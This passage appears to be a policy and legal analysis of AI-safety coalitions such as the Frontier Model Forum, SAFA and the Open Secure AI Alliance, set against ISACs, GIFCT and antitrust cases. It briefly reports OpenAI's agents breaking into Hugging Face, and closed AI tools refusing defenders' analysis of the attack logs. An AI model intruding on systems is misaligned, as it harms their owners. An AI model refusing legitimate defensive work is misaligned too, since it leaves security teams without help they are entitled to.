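An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) usually admits organisations by industry. Small and large banks can both join the financial-sector ISAC, but a toy manufacturer can't. Members report attacks to the centre, often without revealing their names to other members, and its analysts send warnings to the membership. Many centres charge smaller members less, so small firms can afford warnings they could not have produced themselves.

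A bank with two IT staff will probably read hundreds of warnings and send none. Counting contributions would make it look like a free rider, although the other banks also benefit if criminals can't use its systems to reach theirs. A large bank that detects an attack and doesn't report it is a more serious problem, but much harder to identify because nobody else knows what it saw.

Reliable figures on how much ISAC members share are scarce, partly because the centres keep their members' reports confidential. A long membership list shows that firms want the warnings, but not that they contribute any. The ISACs are therefore more useful as examples of how to organise an exchange than as evidence that members share enough.

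### A shared database of terrorist content

Four technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to keep terrorist material off their platforms. By the end of 2025, it had 39 members and a database of about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

A hash is a number computed from a file, such as a video, and used to identify it. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match cropped or compressed versions. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the hash to the database with a label describing the content and the group behind it. Other members can then check their own platforms for the same video.

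Only GIFCT members can contribute to or query its hash-sharing database. They can also say whether they agree with a label, which offers some protection against mistakes, such as one company labelling news footage as propaganda. GIFCT lets members apply their own policies when they find a match, so one company may delete a video that another leaves up as part of a documentary.

#### How small platforms get in

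GIFCT's membership is exclusive, since the organisation, its members and its board all confirm each new member. But none of its six criteria is about size or technical strength. An applicant must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, show interest in technical solutions, publish regular transparency reports, commit to human rights and support civil society groups that challenge extremism.

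Applicants that don't meet the membership requirements get free help. In 2025 GIFCT launched an advisory programme whose staff help platforms write policies, prepare transparency reports and look for terrorist content. Seven platforms joined GIFCT that year, a record. Of the companies that worked with the programme, six publicly committed to human rights and three published their first transparency report.

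These figures are some of the best available evidence that an admission rule can lead applicants to improve, which the FMF's rule is not known to have done. However, the figures come from GIFCT itself, and some of the companies might have made the same changes anyway. A transparency report also costs much less to produce than a frontier model, so a similar programme could help a developer meet the FMF's safety criterion but not its capability criterion.

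Anthropic was one of the seven newcomers, so at least one leading AI developer already has experience of this kind of coalition. X, a founding member as Twitter, left the same year to focus on its internal safety work.

#### What happened when platforms were outside

The Final Boss' newsletter article *Inside the Decline of GIFCT* reports that GIFCT had earlier rejected TikTok's application and denied it access to the shared hash database, even though TikTok had completed the required training and addressed concerns about its ties to China. The article is a weak source for why GIFCT refused. TikTok (2025) announced in November that it had become a member, and said it had already been active in GIFCT's working groups on transparency and incident response. So before it joined, TikTok could help develop the coalition's policies but apparently couldn't check its own videos against the shared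 hashes.

If so, the rule kept one of the world's largest video platforms from using a tool that would have helped it find terrorist videos. Excluding it offered the founders little safety benefit, since the same videos circulate on all their platforms. They may have worried about giving a Chinese-owned company access to the database, although hashes reveal much less than the files.

Small platforms can matter too. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* says that Streamable, a video host then outside GIFCT, appeared to have played a significant role in keeping footage of an attack online. If YouTube removes a user's video, the user can still post a link to a copy on another site. Streamable was one of six platforms that joined GIFCT in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025), but there are always other sites that have not joined.

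#### Participation and free riding

Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, around 5% of the year-end total. GIFCT's published totals are not broken down by company, so one or two large platforms may have supplied nearly all of them. None of the six criteria requires a member to contribute, so a company could apparently query the database for years without adding anything.

This kind of free riding does less harm than a refusal to take part. A small platform that only queries the database still removes terrorist videos, which leaves fewer copies for people to repost elsewhere. A member that joins to help its reputation and rarely acts on a match is more worrying. New Public notes that the system has no enforcement mechanism and no standard for speedy removal, and that companies can cite their membership as proof that they have met their responsibilities.

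Outside experts have examined what goes into the database. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, a research centre, worked with GIFCT on recommendations to make the database more accurate and transparent, according to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025. Reviewing the inclusion criteria is useful but does not show how many members contribute or how quickly they remove what they find.

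At first, GIFCT's database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added attackers' footage of their own violence, and it later added attackers' manifestos and links to terrorist material. The database would have been less useful under the original criteria, because coalition members who all search for material on one list can overlook the same threats.

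### Which findings apply to AI developers

Fixed costs would very likely affect small AI firms as they did small firms in earlier industries. SEMATECH's minimum fee and its requirement that members supply engineers kept out companies that might have learned a lot from it, and an AI start-up with two safety researchers would have the same difficulty. GIFCT's free advice and the ISACs' size-based fees are practical remedies that an AI coalition could copy.

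Anonymous reporting is harder to copy, because there are far fewer frontier developers than banks. Their small number also makes Irwin and Klenow's study hard to repeat. With six members in the FMF and few comparable developers outside it, a change at one company could look like an effect of the coalition. Researchers would learn more by comparing how quickly members and non-members fixed the same weakness.

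SEMATECH's two years of exclusive access made some sense for chip-making methods, but would be far too long for AI, since developers release several generations of models in that time. GIFCT's hashes stay useful much longer because a copy of an old propaganda video still matches its hash years later. A database of known jailbreaks would soon need new entries, since someone using a jailbreak can reword it within minutes. It would also have to hold the actual text, so a leak would be more dangerous than a leak of GIFCT's hashes.

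Exclusion also has different consequences. A chip maker outside SEMATECH might have had higher costs and lower profits, but most of that loss fell on the company and its customers. If an AI developer isn't warned about a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons, the victims may be people who never used its products. Streamable is a better comparison than Cypress, because people could watch and share material on an unprotected platform after others had removed it. SEMATECH's members had good reason to want better technology than outsiders had, but a similar gap in protection around an AI safety coalition would leave attackers with an easier target.

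## What competition law allows

Excluding a competitor from a coalition can break competition law as well as leave the competitor's users exposed. The law limits how far rivals may act together to shut out another company. It also limits what they may tell each other and agree on, because talks about safety can turn into talks about prices or release dates. Admitting more developers reduces the risk of unlawful exclusion but can increase the risk of unlawful coordination, since each new member is another competitor that sees the shared information. Wide membership also makes an agreement to slow down more harmful to customers, who can't turn to a faster developer if every developer has signed.

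In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", which means that companies cannot justify them with good reasons. The federal government, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private parties can recover three times their losses.

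Competition law gives a company acting alone much more freedom than competitors acting together. Anthropic may generally tell Google about a jailbreak without telling Mistral. But if six competitors jointly decide to share nothing with Mistral, a court can examine the decision.

### Refusing a competitor

In the early 1940s, more than 1,200 American newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative whose members supplied it with local news and received everyone else's. Members could not share this news with non-members. A newspaper that competed with no member could join easily. But a member that published in the same city and at the same time of day as an applicant could require the applicant to win a majority vote of the membership and pay a large sum, more than $400,000 in Chicago.

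The Supreme Court found these rules illegal in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). It reasoned that a group of competitors could harm a rival through its rules without controlling all the news, and so rejected AP's argument that newspapers could buy news elsewhere. The remedy was fairly mild, and AP could still choose its members, provided that member newspapers could not block a competitor's application and AP did not consider how admitting the competitor would affect their business. For an AI coalition, the case suggests asking whether a developer would have got in if it had not competed with a member.

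Forty years later, the Court gave cooperatives more freedom. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. It sold to non-members at the same prices but gave members a share of its profits. In 1978 it expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific said it was expelled because the other members objected to its wholesale business, while Northwest said it was because Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

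In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal. Pacific could rely on the per se rule only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. Otherwise, a court had to apply the rule of reason and look at the expulsion's actual effect on competition.

Suppose a developer meets the published criteria of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and the six members still turn it down. If the members' emails show they were worried about the developer's low prices, the refusal looks much like AP's. If the developer had leaked a confidential warning the year before, the members would have a reason unrelated to competition. The developer can build and sell models without the Forum, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The developer's case would be stronger if large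 customers bought only from members, or if it kept losing business because of jailbreaks that the members had already fixed.

The Forum's capability criterion is easier to defend than an unexplained vote because it applies to every applicant. But the members wrote it, and a small developer could argue that they chose it to keep smaller rivals out. Offering that developer the warnings without a board seat would weaken its complaint considerably. Written reasons for a rejection would also help. The 1985 decision doesn't require them, but a jury may infer an anticompetitive motive if a board of six competitors gives no explanation.

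### Standards and certificates

A standards group can exclude a company from a market even if the company never wanted to join the group. Many state and local governments adopted the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code as law. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit (tubing that protects wires in buildings), proposed that the code allow it. A panel of experts approved the proposal, but Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. They won by 394 votes to 390.

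*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose after a private association left Indian Head's product out of its safety code. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before trebling, for the lost sales. Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law protects even when a company's aim is to hurt a rival. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to votes in a private association whose members had money at stake. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested companies from skewing the result.

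The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would not be illegal simply because three competitors founded it. But if its technical panel found that a developer could release open-weight models safely under certain conditions, and the founders rejected the finding because those models were taking their customers, the situation would resemble the conduit case. Seats for independent experts and a published reply to each objection would make this less likely and make an honest decision easier to defend.

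Certification carries a greater legal risk when customers depend on it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its gas burner a seal of approval after subjective tests influenced by competitors. It also alleged that gas companies would not supply fuel for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that this conduct, if proved, would be a per se violation.

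If SAFA certified only its members' models, a non-member could pass every test and still lose a contract with a hospital that required a certificate. This restriction would have no obvious safety purpose. Charging non-members the cost of the tests would pay for the work without forcing them to join. A body might reasonably refuse to certify a developer that would not allow inspections, but it could make inspections a condition of certification instead of membership.

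European guidance points the same way. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain that a standard will normally not restrict competition if four conditions hold:

- Participation in writing it is unrestricted.
- The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with it.
- Anyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

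A body that misses one of these conditions is not automatically breaking the law, but the Commission will look at the effects. The Commission can accept limits on participation where open participation would be very inefficient, and informing and consulting outsiders reduces the harm. In its guidelines, the Commission also warns against giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance, except perhaps for a limited period while that body recovers its start-up costs. SAFA could therefore begin with a small drafting group, but its legal position would be weaker if that group wrote the standard in private and then licensed only one auditor.

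In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has given standards bodies some protection since 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a body's standards development if its procedure is open and balanced, works by consensus and allows appeals. A body that notifies the government is also liable only for actual damages, not triple. But the Act protects the organisation and not the companies that take part, so it would not have helped Allied Tube.

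### What competitors may tell each other

If Google told OpenAI that it would raise its prices in January, OpenAI could raise its own without either company making an explicit promise. Sharing release dates can have a similar effect, because a developer that knows no rival will launch before March has less reason to hurry, or to cut prices in the meantime. Information about capacity is also sensitive, since a company that knows its competitor is short of computing power can charge more without losing many customers.

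Sharing a jailbreak lets the recipient repair its product, and both companies can still compete on price, quality and speed. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court confirmed that even exchanging price information is not always illegal, and it named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the main factors. Courts also consider how recent and specific the information is. Frontier AI has few developers, which counts against an exchange, so the content of what they share matters more.

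Test results are harder to classify. The European guidelines treat future product characteristics that matter to customers as sensitive information, and a warning about what an unreleased model can do may fall into that category. The sender could reduce the risk by leaving out the model's name, its general scores and its launch date.

Technical cooperation can also become a cartel. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, which had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. It alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

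AI developers would risk breaking competition law if they shared a jailbreak and then agreed that none of them would offer stronger protection than the others. Agreeing on a date to publish the jailbreak is easier to justify, since attackers could otherwise use it against whichever company was slowest to fix its model. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and seems fairly safe as long as members keep to those subjects.

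#### American protections for sharing

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, noting that such information is usually technical and very different from current or future prices. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted private companies from antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The Act does not protect price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans.

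A jailbreak that makes an agent hand over a customer's files probably counts as an indicator, because it defeats a control that protects data. The exemption may not cover a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a virus more contagious, even though it is more dangerous, because no data is stolen and no computer system is damaged. Companies could probably still share it lawfully under the rule of reason, but they would have to defend the sharing on its merits.

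The exemption is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. An extension passed in early 2026 ran only until 30 September 2026, so a company that wants to rely on it after that date has to check whether Congress has renewed it.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses for conduct that the notice describes. The government then publishes the partners' names and the purpose of their work. The Act doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them. It also generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it would do little to protect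 companies that agreed to slow their own training.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By late June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into what new guidance should contain, and Felstead reported that several submissions had asked for protection for safety work between AI developers. Even helpful guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

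### Agreeing to slow training

An agreement to slow training limits what companies produce, which is one of the things antitrust law most clearly forbids. The legal risk depends on the agreement's design, as Felstead shows with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model. Other developers are told and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once a defined safety threshold is met.

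If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat the contract as a per se violation. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

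To trust a pause, companies would want a written commitment, a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. Those terms would also be the best evidence against the companies, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use each one to prove that a binding agreement existed.

Safety may not be an accepted defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead says a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. But a company that relied on this would risk triple damages if the court disagreed.

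The engineers had banned a form of price competition, whereas a safety test leaves companies free to compete once they pass. This suggests a legal difference between two agreements that might each delay the same model by three months. In one, developers agree not to release a model until it resists a published set of jailbreaks. In the other, they agree not to start a larger training run before July. The first is closer to an ordinary product standard, and a company with better safeguards can meet it sooner. The second delays everyone however careful they are, so it would be much harder to defend.

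### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a plan with three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider international arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

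He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least enable them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). It is arguable how narrow this waiver would be. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The labs most need protection when discussing such limits, but customers also have the most to lose from those discussions.

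OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that OpenAI would welcome a federal safety framework. He also said that the company could start reassuring people immediately, without a new law or any exemption, the Los Angeles Times reports. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant work that each company can do without its competitors' agreement, such as letting in evaluators. Including joint limits on training would make his claim much bolder, but he did not say that he meant those too.

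Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in Northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the subscribers accuse the companies of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

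The plaintiffs rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the coordination to July, when leading AI labs signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow for safety, but object to companies arranging this among themselves.

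American courts won't infer an agreement from similar statements alone, but they don't require a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy against film distributors that had all received the same proposal, knew that the others had received it, and went along with it. The July statement could help the plaintiffs because courts look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone, and the labs had said that competition discouraged each of them from slowing alone.

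Amodei's essay also helps the defendants, since he described coordination between companies as something still to be arranged, with the government's support. Endorsing an idea in public is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, which would be difficult if no company delayed training or releasing a model. Their case looks weak on the public statements alone, but private messages about which company would delay its training run for another's could change that.

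Donald Trump showed little sympathy for the reasoning behind a waiver and dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". A promise from his administration not to prosecute would have been of limited use anyway, because the subscribers could still have sued.

The Defense Production Act already provides stronger protection. It gives companies an antitrust defence for a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence, if the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries of protective equipment. But the procedure requires government supervision, so it would not suit companies that wanted to talk without officials involved.

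By November, Amodei was asking for a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the most advanced models (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem, as Felstead had argued in June, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. It would also bind developers that refused to cooperate.

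Legislation creates a different problem for smaller competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. The developer Cohere has also alleged a cartel. Antitrust law could do little about such rules, because it allows companies to lobby for laws that hurt their rivals. With legislation, the established companies would no longer need a waiver, but small developers would have to defend their interests in Congress instead of in court.

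### Does the White House Accord protect its signatories?

Trump and six company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company is to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

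The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will therefore have to settle much between themselves.

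The clause on meetings almost certainly gives the developers no immunity. A president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary statement, and the reported text contains no exemption. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices argued that federal officials had known about the programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court said that official approval gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised it.

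The accord could still help in a dispute about why the companies met, because a published safety purpose makes regular meetings among six technology companies less suspicious. But regular meetings also give competitors more chances to discuss other things, and plaintiffs often point to such opportunities. The companies would be wise to have a lawyer present, keep to a written agenda and leave release dates off it.

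The deadlines for external auditors and minimum internal standards come from a meeting with officials on 3 December. At that meeting, the companies also agreed to form their internal teams and announce how they would implement their controls by 31 December 2026. CNA reports that they "will aim to" have their independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. A company can do all of this without knowing what its competitors are doing, so these deadlines carry little antitrust risk.

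The shared standards are more likely to cause trouble, particularly for companies that had no part in writing them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the September event but did not sign, and no smaller developers signed either. If the six publish a voluntary standard that anyone can use, outsiders have little to complain about. If government agencies or large customers start to require it, the six will need to show that they consulted other developers and chose its terms for safety reasons.

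## How left-out AI developers formed rival bodies

A developer that can't get into a coalition can sue, or it can help start another, which may be quicker. In Example B, two developers shut out of a pool of four both gained by forming their own pool. Real developers need more than a motive, because someone has to write the rules, recruit members and pay staff before the new body offers anything.

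If exclusion leads to a rival body, events should run roughly like this:

1. Some developers lack access to a coalition's findings or a vote on its rules.
2. An event such as an attack or a proposed law makes that more costly.
3. A convenor, usually a large company, pays to organise an alternative.
4. Members join because the alternative has a different rule.

Even a perfect match would not prove that exclusion was the cause, since companies with a common interest might have formed the same body anyway. A company that applied to a coalition, was rejected, and then helped found its rival would be better evidence, but no founder of the bodies below is known to have done that.

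### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, a little over four months after four other developers announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). More than 50 organisations took part, including Intel, AMD, Oracle, Hugging Face, the research laboratory CERN, and universities such as Cornell and Imperial College London. They wanted to promote open AI, meaning models, tools and tests that others could download, study and change.

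Meta had some reason to feel left out of the FMF. It had released Llama 2, then one of the strongest open-weight models, eight days before the FMF's announcement. But Meta isn't known to have applied, and Llama 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, so Meta might have failed the original membership test, which required models more capable than any existing one. IBM's models were further behind.

The most likely trigger was a provision in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 that called for a study of the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. Companies that released such models had good reason to organise before officials decided whether to restrict them. FMF membership would not have helped them much with this, because the FMF doesn't lobby. Meta would therefore have had a use for the AI Alliance even if it had been in the FMF from the start.

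Meta joined the FMF in May 2024 and was not required to leave the AI Alliance. Amazon joined the same month without having founded a rival body, so founding one was not necessary for admission, though the AI Alliance's existence may have made the FMF more willing to admit Meta.

Meta's entry into the FMF did not help the universities and small companies that had joined Meta in the AI Alliance. They still could not meet the FMF's capability criterion, and the AI Alliance had no private channel for warnings like the one the FMF later set up. When a rival body depends on one powerful convenor, the older coalition can admit that convenor and still exclude the other members.

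### The Open Secure AI Alliance

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff turned to AI models to help them go through more than 17,000 recorded actions and work out what the agents had done. Closed AI tools blocked the work because they could not distinguish attackers from defenders, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*.

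To find out what a malicious command did, a defender has to show the command to the model. An attacker who wants to improve the command sends much the same text, so a safeguard that checks only the text will block both requests.

Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers to analyse the actions and contain the intrusion. No provider could refuse the requests, and Hugging Face didn't have to send another company the logs, which might have contained passwords or customers' data.

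Nvidia is an interested party because it releases open models and sells the chips they run on. In its account, Nvidia doesn't name the closed tools or say how many requests they refused. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face asked any provider to lift the block. A provider could reduce the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing some safeguards for them, but a team that hadn't registered before an attack would still be blocked.

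The incident fits the second step, the trigger, better than the first. Hugging Face lacked access to closed models when it needed them because of a restriction on a product, not a coalition's admission rule. Nvidia complained about closed models in its statement and didn't mention the FMF. The incident would have strengthened the case for open models even if the FMF had admitted everyone.

The timing also suggests that the organisers had started earlier. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and the alliance launched six days later with dozens of members. In the previous week, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Dell and others had signed an open letter defending open-weight models, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The break-in may have given an existing campaign a much better example. The alliance also used its founding statement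 to ask regulators not to impose blanket restrictions on open models, so its members wanted political support as well as security tools.

#### How many founders?

SiliconANGLE reported roughly two dozen founding members, but the Linux Foundation named 37 on launch day. Nvidia's own list had 122 names in October, all labeled "inaugural partners". Some of these, including Amazon, Cohere and Mistral, were not on the launch-day list, so the 122 are better read as the early membership than as the companies present at the start.

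Nvidia helped organise the alliance by contributing software, including NOOA, a framework that makes it easier to test and trace what an agent does. Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Microsoft added PyRIT, which helps developers attack their own models to find weaknesses. Anyone can use these tools, including OpenAI. But Amazon had made Cedar open source in 2023 and Microsoft had released PyRIT in 2024, so the alliance has added less than a list of contributions suggests.

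OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on Nvidia's list. The headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* said there was "no room" for them, but the article gives no evidence that anyone turned them away. Google's absence is only partial, because the list includes Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. Meta is also missing, although it signed the open letter.

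### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), helped found the FMF, and each has a seat on its board. But they had failed to get the government-backed standards body they wanted.

AI executives had asked G7 leaders for "a U.S.-led standards body", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the organisation would need expensive experts and a lot of computing. OpenAI later said its work with Google and Anthropic grew out of this proposal, The Straits Times reported.

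Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. FINRA has power because federal law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join it, and a government agency supervises it. Unlike a broker under FINRA, an AI developer that disliked SAFA's rules could move to a more lenient body, unless a law or its customers prevented it.

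The three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李. Officials then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The attack on Hugging Face made the work more urgent.

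SAFA's planners intend it to do four things:

- Support outside testing of models before release.
- Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises.
- Set up a system of qualifications for independent auditors.

It is undecided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some testing, but some working group members doubt it has the resources for all the tests that frontier models now need. If both bodies test models, developers could face two sets of requests for access to the same unreleased system.

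The three companies already have the FMF, so it is unclear why they need a new organisation. They may think that certifying auditors and testing models would be too large a change for a body that mainly shares information and publishes guidance. Another possible reason is that Meta sits on the FMF's board, and if it opposes stricter oversight there too, the three companies could agree on standards more easily without it. This second explanation is an inference, and it doesn't account for why the planners also left out Microsoft and Amazon, which are not known to have opposed the idea.

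#### Who decides what counts as frontier

SAFA has no settled membership rule, but it would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, so the definition of "frontier" would affect developers that never joined. If it set the threshold at the level of its founders' newest models, Meta and most open-weight developers would avoid the tests, even though some of their models might be dangerous. A threshold at the level of last year's best models would require many more developers to take tests they had not helped write.

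Either threshold could be reasonable on safety grounds and also suit the founders commercially. A high one would let them present themselves as the only frontier companies, while a low one would impose costs on smaller competitors. Outsiders could judge the choice better if SAFA published the evidence that models above the line were more dangerous than those below it.

The choice of leaders matters for the same reason. 李 reports that the working group discussed former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden, for senior positions, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know a great deal about dangerous capabilities, but an adviser connected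 with OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether OpenAI's models passed.

#### Has SAFA launched?

SAFA does not appear to be operating yet, although at least one online article treats it as if it were. In September, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and there was no public sign of a launch by early December. On 2 December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reviewed the labs' proposals from the previous 11 weeks and listed the voluntary White House accord but no new standards body. SAFA is therefore a second organisation planned by insiders, and nobody yet knows whether anyone else will join.

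### Cohere's "cartel" charge

Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. On 13 September 2026 its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of using fear to win control over everyone else's rules. He called their proposal "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He was responding to an essay Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published the day before. OpenAI did not confirm the plan for a standards body until two days later, but Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules applies to SAFA as well.

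Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails and that its risks are serious. His main evidence is the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms a special status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later, still only three firms had it. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated them, and the firms gave their highest grade to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

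Gomez simplifies this history a little, since the Commission recognised several more firms in the 1980s and early 1990s before mergers brought the number back to three, but the comparison is still useful. The same problems could arise if SAFA approved only a few auditors, the developers paid them, and nobody knew how another auditor could qualify. But financial regulations gave the ratings legal weight, whereas nobody would have to use SAFA's approved auditors unless governments or customers required it.

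The word "cartel" suits Amodei's proposal for joint limits on the pace of development better than it suits SAFA. A cartel restricts what its members sell, and none of SAFA's four planned functions does that directly. Gomez's stronger argument against SAFA is that a few companies would decide who could compete, even if each still sold as much as it liked.

Cohere's CEO would prefer that governments and the public develop solutions, consulting industry and coordinating across countries. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that in Toronto on 15 September he also praised Donald Trump's opposition to self-regulation. But Trump has shown little interest in government regulation either. If governments write no rules and companies may not write them together, each developer has to set its own, which does not restrain careless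 developers.

#### What the organisers have said

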